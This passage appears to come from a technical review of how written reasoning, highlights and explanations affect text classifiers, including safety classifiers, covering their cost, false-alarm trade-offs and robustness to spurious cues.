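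Reasoning added 3.3 points on the custom policies, but nearly all of that came from the test where the setting changes what is acceptable. The score on that test rose from 81.8 to 88.2, while the score on the advice test rose only from 87.1 to 87.6. Repeated answers from the same reasoning model varied by about two points on the setting test, so the gain there is probably real, though its exact size is uncertain. Na expected reasoning to help on this kind of task because the model has to read an unfamiliar rule and apply it against its habits. Full-length reasoning also beat one-sentence reasoning here, which it did not do on the standard tests.

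Sreedhar and colleagues argue that reasoning also lets a model learn from less data, because training on 5,000 items worked as well as training on the full set. But the main results don't include a label-only model trained on 5,000 items, and label-only training might level off just as early. Na's encoder reached 81.4 with a quarter of its training data, within 1.5 points of its score with all the data.

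The test labels are also uncertain. Liu and colleagues asked three annotators to relabel a sample of their model's mistakes after reading the model's reasoning. With the corrected labels, the F1 of the largest GuardReasoner model on harmful requests rose from 81.1 to 89.9. Another screening model, Llama Guard 3, gained only 0.9 points from the same corrections. The annotators saw only items where the GuardReasoner model disagreed with the original label, so the corrections could only raise its score. Some of the original labels were probably wrong, but this method cannot give a fair estimate of how many.

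### What reasoning costs, and whether it changes the verdict

Na estimates that reasoning takes about 100 times as much computation as the encoder's single pass. This assumes a full pass over the input for every token the model writes. In practice, decoders store their earlier calculations and process only the new token each time, so the real ratio should be smaller. Liu and colleagues timed models of the same size with and without reasoning. At 8 billion parameters, reasoning raised the output from 17 to 260 tokens per item and the time from 13.9 to 35.8 milliseconds, about 2.6 times as long. Sreedhar and colleagues found a similar ratio of 2.7, or 1.35 with one sentence of reasoning. These figures come from servers that process many items at once, and they would differ on a single small device.

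Writing out the reasons first is harder to justify if, as Na argues, it seldom corrects the model's initial verdict. When the model wrote its reasoning several times for the same input, the majority verdict changed on only 5.08% of inputs. Na also trained a simple classifier to read the verdict from the network's internal state at the end of the reasoning, then applied it to earlier states. The classifier's average confidence that the text was harmful was 0.67 both near the start and at the end.

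Neither test compares the verdict after reasoning with the one the same model would have given without it. If reasoning reliably moved an item from "harmful" to "harmless", resampling would find no change, because every sample would end at "harmless". The average could also be 0.67 at both points even if individual items moved in opposite directions. A direct test would record the model's answer before it starts to reason.

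*Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) came closer to this by measuring the probability of "unsafe" after every token of the reasoning. For one harmless message, the probability rose from 9% to 99%. Averaged over all the harmless texts that a model wrongly flagged, it also climbed steadily. So reasoning can change a verdict, at least from right to wrong. But these texts were selected because they ended in false alarms, which guarantees a high final probability. The same curves for harmful texts that the model correctly caught would show whether reasoning corrects as many verdicts as it makes wrong.

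*Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets* includes a similar trace for an entailment item. The probability of the correct answer fluctuated for most of the explanation and then jumped at a single point. The researchers had expected it to rise gradually as each step reduced the uncertainty.

### Catching harmful text with few false alarms

Accuracy and F1 depend on where the classifier draws the line between harmful and harmless, which is usually at a probability of 50%. A company that screens millions of ordinary messages may accept false alarms on only 1% of harmless messages, so recall at that rate is what matters. Chegini and colleagues measured this with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model fine-tuned on the GuardReasoner data. Their score was the probability the model gave to "unsafe" as the next word after any reasoning.

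With reasoning and the usual 50% threshold, the model's accuracy was 80.6%. It caught 76.9% of harmful texts but also flagged 15.3% of harmless ones. At a higher threshold that flagged only 1% of harmless texts, it caught 13.8% of harmful texts with reasoning and 40.0% without it. Reasoning still generally gave higher accuracy across the models and tasks tested.

This happens because reasoning pushes the scores towards 0 and 1. Suppose a test contains 1,000 harmless texts. A 1% limit on false alarms allows ten, so the threshold must be above the score of the eleventh-highest harmless text. If the model gives 150 harmless texts a score of 0.99 after reasoning, the threshold must be above 0.99, and the classifier misses every harmful text that scores below it. Without reasoning, more of the model's mistakes had scores between 0.3 and 0.7, so a higher threshold could remove them and keep many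 of the harmful texts.

Recall at a fixed false-positive rate depends only on how the texts are ranked. Stretching every score in the same way leaves the ranking unchanged, so polarised scores reduce recall only when harmless texts end up ranked above harmful ones. Na found a similar gap, with recall of 44.8% for the label-only encoder and 10.1% for the reasoning model at a 1% false-positive rate. The two models also differ in architecture, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning, and Na warns that the result may depend on how one extracts a score from the reasoning model.

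Some of the individual results rest on very few texts. On XSTest, a set of 446 replies, many of which look harmful but are not, recall at a 1% false-positive rate was zero with reasoning. That limit allows at most four false alarms, so a few confident mistakes decide the outcome. The average over nine test sets is more reliable.

These results seem to contradict the better calibration in *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets*, probably because the two teams measured confidence differently. That paper counted how many of ten sampled answers agreed, each after its own explanation, while Chegini and colleagues used the probability after a single explanation. A model may be almost certain after any one explanation and still reach different labels after different ones. Averaging over several explanations, as in the sum at the start, would recover some of that uncertainty, but it multiplies the computation.

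Asking the model to state its confidence in words or numbers works worse. On several datasets, those scores gave zero recall at 1% false positives, although reasoning improved them modestly. Chegini and colleagues got better results by combining the model's scores with and without reasoning, which kept the higher accuracy of reasoning and the better recall of answering without it.

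## Using explanations to turn a classifier away from spurious cues

Most tests of explanations draw the training and test texts from the same source. Such tests can miss one benefit researchers hope for, that explanations stop a classifier from relying on a spurious cue. If the cue also predicts the label in the test texts, a classifier can use it without losing accuracy, and may even score lower by ignoring it. The benefit would appear only on shifted data, where the cue no longer predicts the label. Explanations could therefore be worth collecting even when they do not improve ordinary test accuracy.

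Suppose a team trains a filter on 1,000 social media posts. By chance, all 500 offensive posts contain an "@" before a username, and none of the 500 harmless ones do. The rule "offensive if it contains @" fits every label. A rule based on content might fit only 95% of them, because some insults are subtle, so training favours the "@" rule. If half of new offensive posts and half of new harmless posts contain an "@", the "@" rule is right 50% of the time, while the content rule is still right 95% of the time.

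If each training post comes with a reason, such as "This post implies that women are not competent," a model that learns to write the reason needs information about the post's content, and it may then use that information to predict the label. But it can still use the "@" as well. In Hase and Bansal's artificial task, a classifier that read the right explanations still did not single out the feature that determined the label.

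### Removing the highlighted words

Highlights show a classifier the right features more directly. Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007), in *Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, collected them for film reviews. For each highlighted phrase, they made a contrast example, a copy of the review without that phrase. A classifier that relies on the right evidence should be less confident in its label for the copy.

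Their classifier was a support vector machine, which gives a review $x$ the score $w\cdot x$. The label $y$ is 1 for a favourable review and −1 for an unfavourable one. With $v$ as the copy, training asks for

$$y\,(w\cdot x)\ge 1,\qquad y\,(w\cdot x-w\cdot v)\ge\mu$$

and allows some slack on both. Suppose the highlighted phrase is "the romance was enchanting", the review scores 1.5 and the copy scores 1.4. If $\mu$ is 0.5, the difference of 0.1 is too small, so training increases the weights of words such as "enchanting". Dividing the second condition by $\mu$ turns $(x-v)/\mu$ into one more training example with the label $y$, so ordinary software can do the rest.

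With 1,600 training reviews, highlights raised accuracy on 200 test reviews from 88.5% to 92.2%. Highlighting only half of the reviews gave 91.7%. Highlighting roughly doubled annotation time for three of four annotators and more than quadrupled it for the fourth. The gain is smaller for equal annotation time. If highlighting doubles the time, 800 highlighted reviews take about as long to annotate as 1,600 labelled ones, and they gave 89.3% accuracy against 88.5%. The test reviews came from the same collection as the training reviews, so the experiment shows that highlights can help a classifier find useful words, but not that they protect it from spurious cues. The classifier also had no pretraining, whereas a modern encoder has already learned from pretraining that "enchanting" is praise.

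### Pulling attention towards the highlights

For neural networks, the usual method adds a penalty to the loss. Hartmann and Sonntag give its general form:

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{label}}+\lambda\sum_i \mathrm{dist}(a_i,\hat a_i)$$

Here $a_i$ is 1 if a person highlighted word $i$ and 0 otherwise, and $\hat a_i$ is the importance the model gives that word. This importance can be an attention weight, which sets how much the network uses the word, or an attribution score, which estimates how much the word affects the prediction. A common distance is $-a_i\ln\hat a_i-(1-a_i)\ln(1-\hat a_i)$. If the highlight for the baby item is "blonde", the word adds 2.30 to the penalty at an attention weight of 0.1 and 0.69 at a weight of 0.5. Attention weights normally add up to one, so ten highlighted words cannot all have a weight near one, and the target is only a rough guide.

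This approach treats every highlighted word as equally useful. Carton, Kanoria and Tan (2021) tested that assumption in *What to Learn, and How*, using reading-comprehension questions from MultiRC. An ordinary BERT got 68% of the items right from the full text and 74% from the highlighted sentences alone. Removing about 40% of the highlighted words eliminated this advantage, while adding the same number of irrelevant words did much less harm. Some highlights were also misleading. BERT got about a quarter of the items wrong from the highlights alone, but it got 27% of those items right from the full text.

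In their system, one BERT learns to predict the human highlights and another classifies the text using those predictions. Based on these findings, they added three options. Training could penalize a missed highlight up to five times as heavily, the first network could choose whole sentences, and the second could see every word, with a mark for importance, instead of only the highlighted ones. The table gives accuracy for the best combination.

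| Dataset | BERT, labels only | Plain highlight supervision | Best combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiRC | 68.1 | 67.0 | 71.2 |
| FEVER (checking claims against Wikipedia) | 90.2 | 90.7 | 91.5 |
| e-SNLI | 89.7 | 87.8 | 90.1 |

The gain on e-SNLI is not statistically significant. The gains on the other two datasets are, but each comes from the best of 72 versions, while the label-only model was not picked from a similar range of settings. Training only on the highlights that led BERT to the right answer did not improve accuracy on any dataset and lowered it on two, possibly because it left fewer highlights to learn from.

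In *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025) tested whether sufficiency can identify in advance which highlights are worth training on. Sufficiency is the probability a model gives the correct label from the full text minus the probability it gives that label from the highlighted words alone. If the model gives the correct label, "favourable", a probability of 0.7 from a whole sentence and 0.9 from the words "the greatest family-oriented", the score is −0.2. A low score should mean that the highlight is informative.

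They applied the attention penalty to four models of 110 to 160 million parameters on 14 versions of six tasks. Highlights raised F1 in 27 of the 56 combinations, about as often as expected by chance, and in about ten of these the gain was consistent across three training runs. Sufficiency did not predict the gains. Its correlation with BERT's gain across the six datasets was −0.49, which could easily be chance with so few points ($p=0.33$).

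Some models were most often correct on the texts with the highest scores, which were supposed to be the worst. Kamp and colleagues read this as a sign that the score measures how context and highlights interact. Another, simpler reason is that the score can be high only if the full text already gives the correct label a high probability.

One task involved a natural shift, with models trained to recognise arguments in sentences about some topics and tested on sentences about others. Highlights raised BERT's F1 by 14% in relative terms on new topics but only 1% on familiar ones, as one would expect if they steer a model away from topic words. The other three models did not gain on new topics, so the benefit may depend on how BERT uses attention. Kamp and colleagues also cite a 2025 paper by Ferreira, Titov and Aziz, in which guiding a model with highlights did not reliably improve classification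 on data from another source.

### Written explanations against a planted cue

The strongest results come from work with written explanations and artificial cues. In *Explanation-based Finetuning Makes Models More Robust to Spurious Cues*, Ludan, Meng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models to write an explanation and then the label. They used four binary tasks: judging claims (CREAK), entailment (e-SNLI), choosing the more sensible of two sentences (ComVE), and spotting offensive posts (SBIC).

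To plant a cue, they selected 500 training items that had the cue and one label, and 500 that lacked the cue and had the other label. The cues were a text longer than the median, a first verb in the present tense, a plural first noun, and membership in one of two clusters of similar texts. In the 500 test items, the cue was not linked to the label. The drop is the accuracy after training on 1,000 ordinary items minus the accuracy after training on the skewed ones. The table gives the drop in percentage points for GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters, averaged over the four tasks.

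| Planted cue | Drop, labels only | Drop, with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 20.0 | 11.4 |
| Present tense | 7.3 | 1.9 |
| Cluster of similar texts | 14.0 | 3.9 |
| Plural noun | 10.0 | 1.8 |

Explanations cut the average drop from 20 points to 5 on e-SNLI, from 15 to 6 on CREAK, from 11 to 4 on SBIC, and from 5 to 4 on ComVE.

A small drop in accuracy is not useful if the model was already inaccurate, so the next table gives accuracy itself, averaged over the four tasks and, for the skewed data, also over the four cues. Random guessing would be 50% accurate.

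| Model (parameters) | Ordinary training data, labels only | Ordinary, with explanations | Skewed, labels only | Skewed, with explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5 (220 million) | 71.9 | 53.0 | 62.0 | 49.7 |
| GPT-3 Ada (2.7 billion) | 79.7 | 66.5 | 56.0 | 57.8 |
| GPT-3 Babbage (6.7 billion) | 83.2 | 76.8 | 58.7 | 63.8 |
| GPT-3 Curie (13 billion) | 86.4 | 81.3 | 64.6 | 73.0 |
| GPT-3 Davinci (175 billion) | 88.0 | 86.2 | 75.2 | 81.5 |

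T5 looks robust by the first measure, since its accuracy fell by only three points with explanations, but it was hardly better than guessing with either training set. Ludan and colleagues conclude that larger models benefit more, but this holds only up to 13 billion parameters, where the gain on skewed data is 8.4 points. The largest model gained 6.3. At every size, explanations lowered accuracy when the training data had no planted cue.

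Explanations also help only when the cue is very strong. On e-SNLI, the team varied the correlation between the cluster cue and the label. At 0.6, GPT-3 scored 85.8% with labels only and 82.8% with explanations. At 0.8, the scores were 84.2% and 87.0%, and at 1.0 they were 61.4% and 79.8%. When cue and label are both evenly split, a correlation of 0.8 means the cue matches the label on 90% of the training items, and few cues in ordinary datasets are that reliable.

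Explanations had mixed results against cues chosen to suit each dataset. When words for women marked entailment in e-SNLI, explanations raised accuracy from 55.8% to 86.6%. When an "@" marked offensive posts, they lowered accuracy from 42.6% to 38.3%, and the model's predictions still matched the presence of the "@" almost perfectly. A single symbol may be so easy to detect that the model relies on it despite the explanations. Ludan and colleagues illustrate their method with this same cue, using a post that the model trained with explanations classified correctly. On the other two tasks, explanations lowered accuracy by 1.5 and 3.2 points.

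Most of the gain comes from the content of the explanations. On CREAK and e-SNLI, real explanations added 10.3 points on skewed data, while explanations taken from other items with the same label added 2.9. People do not have to write all the explanations. Training on explanations that GPT-3 generated from ten human examples gave gains of 8.3 and 10.1 points, compared with 10.0 and 13.1 for human explanations.

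However, a few balanced examples may be an easier remedy. The team put ten e-SNLI items without the planted pattern into the prompt of the model fine-tuned on skewed labels. This raised its average accuracy from 71.4% to 79.8%, a gain nearly two thirds as large as that from fine-tuning on 1,000 explanations. Adding explanations to those ten examples lowered accuracy to 74.4%.

### Cues that were already in the data

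Ross, Peters and Marasović (2022), in *Does Self-Rationalization Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, looked for spurious cues already present in unmodified training data. In SNLI, "nobody" and "sleeping" appear with contradiction far more often than expected by chance, as does "outdoors" with entailment. The strongest cue is word overlap. A hypothesis that shares at least 80% of its words with the premise is usually entailed, but "The cat chased the dog" does not follow from "The dog chased the cat".

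The researchers trained six models of 140 to 774 million parameters to write the label and then the explanation, using 1,000 to 100,000 SNLI pairs. The tests included a hard subset of SNLI, in which the cues point to the wrong label; HANS, which targets shortcuts such as word overlap; and CAD, in which people edited sentences so that the label changed. The table gives results for the large version of BART, a model similar in kind to T5, trained on 1,000 pairs. Changes are in points, with the standard error over five runs.

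| Test set | Labels only | Change with explanations | Change with shuffled explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SNLI | 84.6 | +1.1 ± 0.2 | −0.6 ± 0.4 |
| CAD | 71.2 | +1.8 ± 0.3 | −2.1 ± 0.5 |
| HANS | 50.2 | +0.4 ± 0.2 | +0.9 ± 0.5 |
| Hard subset of SNLI | 73.8 | +2.0 ± 0.9 | −2.5 ± 1.6 |

The gains are small, and on HANS the model performed at chance with or without explanations. With more training data, explanations tended to lower most models' scores on the hard items, and they lowered both T5 models' scores on HANS at every training size. Within each model family, explanations generally helped the larger model more or hurt it less. On CommonsenseQA, explanations of why the right answer is right raised BART's accuracy by 2.2 points, while explanations of why the other answers are wrong lowered it by 4.1.

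The two fine-tuning studies disagree less than their titles suggest. Ross and colleagues' models are the same size as the T5 model that explanations made worse in the planted-cue experiments, and both studies found that larger models do better. The cues in SNLI are also weaker than planted ones, and explanations did not help GPT-3 with weak cues either. But Ross and colleagues' models wrote the label before the explanation, while Ludan and colleagues' models did the reverse. Neither team varied the order, so its effect on reliance on cues is unknown.

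Gains on one robustness test also only weakly predict gains on another. Across all of Ross and colleagues' settings, the changes on CAD and HANS had a correlation of 0.27. A claim that explanations make a classifier "more robust" should therefore specify the test.

### Explained prompts on adversarial data

Adding explanations to prompts does little for ordinary e-SNLI accuracy, but the results differ on adversarial test sets, which people build to defeat shortcuts. In *Using Natural Language Explanations to Improve Robustness of In-context Learning*, He, Wu and colleagues (2023) tested eight-example prompts on eight such sets, covering entailment and whether two sentences mean the same thing. The examples came from ordinary datasets, and the explanations were written either by humans or by GPT-3.5 after it read one human explanation per label. The table gives average accuracy over all test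 sets, including two ordinary ones.

| Model | Labels only | Human explanations | GPT-3.5's explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 50.3 | 53.5 | 57.1 |
| Zephyr 7B | 59.8 | 59.3 | 65.5 |
| Vicuna 30B | 61.4 | 59.8 | 65.4 |
| Llama 2 70B | 60.3 | 57.7 | 63.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | 62.4 | 66.2 | 69.7 |

Generated explanations helped all five models, while human ones helped only two. The reason seems to be that the models imitated the style of the explanations they were shown. Given the premise "None of them supported her" and the hypothesis "One of them supported her", Zephyr copied the human style and wrote that if none supported her, then one did not. After seeing GPT-3.5's explanations, it wrote that the hypothesis contradicts the premise. When GPT-3.5 had no human-written examples to follow, its explanations were long and lowered Mistral's average to 46.4%, but short ones raised it to 56.2%.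 Explanations that didn't match their examples pushed GPT-3.5 well below its labels-only score, so an explanation has to fit its example.

He et al. show that an ordinary test set can favour a method that does worse on adversarial examples. On SNLI, retrieving similar labelled examples for each new pair raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 71.9% to 77.4%, while explanations raised it to 75.5%. On the seven adversarial entailment sets, retrieval lowered accuracy from 61.4% to 59.5%, while explanations raised it to 69.8%.

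*Exploring Explanations Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning* repeated the experiment on models from 2024 and early 2025. It also added a variant in which each example has an explanation for every possible label, and the model chooses the most valid explanation. The table averages results over eight shifted test sets and two ordinary ones.

| Model | Shifted, labels only | Shifted, explained | Shifted, every label explained | Ordinary, labels only | Ordinary, explained | Ordinary, every label explained |
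|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72.3 | 74.5 | 77.2 | 87.3 | 86.4 | 84.6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 74.4 | 74.3 | 76.3 | 86.4 | 84.0 | 81.7 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 68.7 | 71.4 | 75.3 | 84.1 | 83.8 | 82.8 |
| Phi-4 14B | 70.3 | 72.7 | 74.8 | 83.3 | 85.3 | 75.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 58.9 | 61.4 | 62.0 | 66.9 | 69.9 | 70.1 |

The gain from explained examples has shrunk from between 3.3 and 7.3 points in the earlier study to between zero and 2.7. On PAWS, a set of sentence pairs that may or may not be paraphrases, explained examples lowered the scores of all five models. Explaining every label did better on shifted data but lowered Phi-4's score on ordinary data by almost eight points, so it suits a team that expects its new texts to differ from its examples.

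The same paper includes a control that He and colleagues lacked, in which the model gets labelled examples and an instruction to think step by step. On ANLI, the hardest of the shifted sets, GPT-4o averaged 64.4% with labelled examples alone, 68.2% with explained examples, and 68.8% with labelled examples and the instruction. The gain from explained examples therefore came from getting the model to reason, which the one-sentence instruction did equally well. GPT-4o reached 70.9% with examples that explained every label, but an instruction to consider each label, without such examples, did not match that.

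These adversarial sets are all artificial, with sentences either generated by rule or checked by hand to defeat known shortcuts. A deployed classifier more often has to handle new topics, new writers or new slang. Of the experiments here, only the one on arguments about unfamiliar topics tested that kind of change directly, and highlights helped one of its four models.
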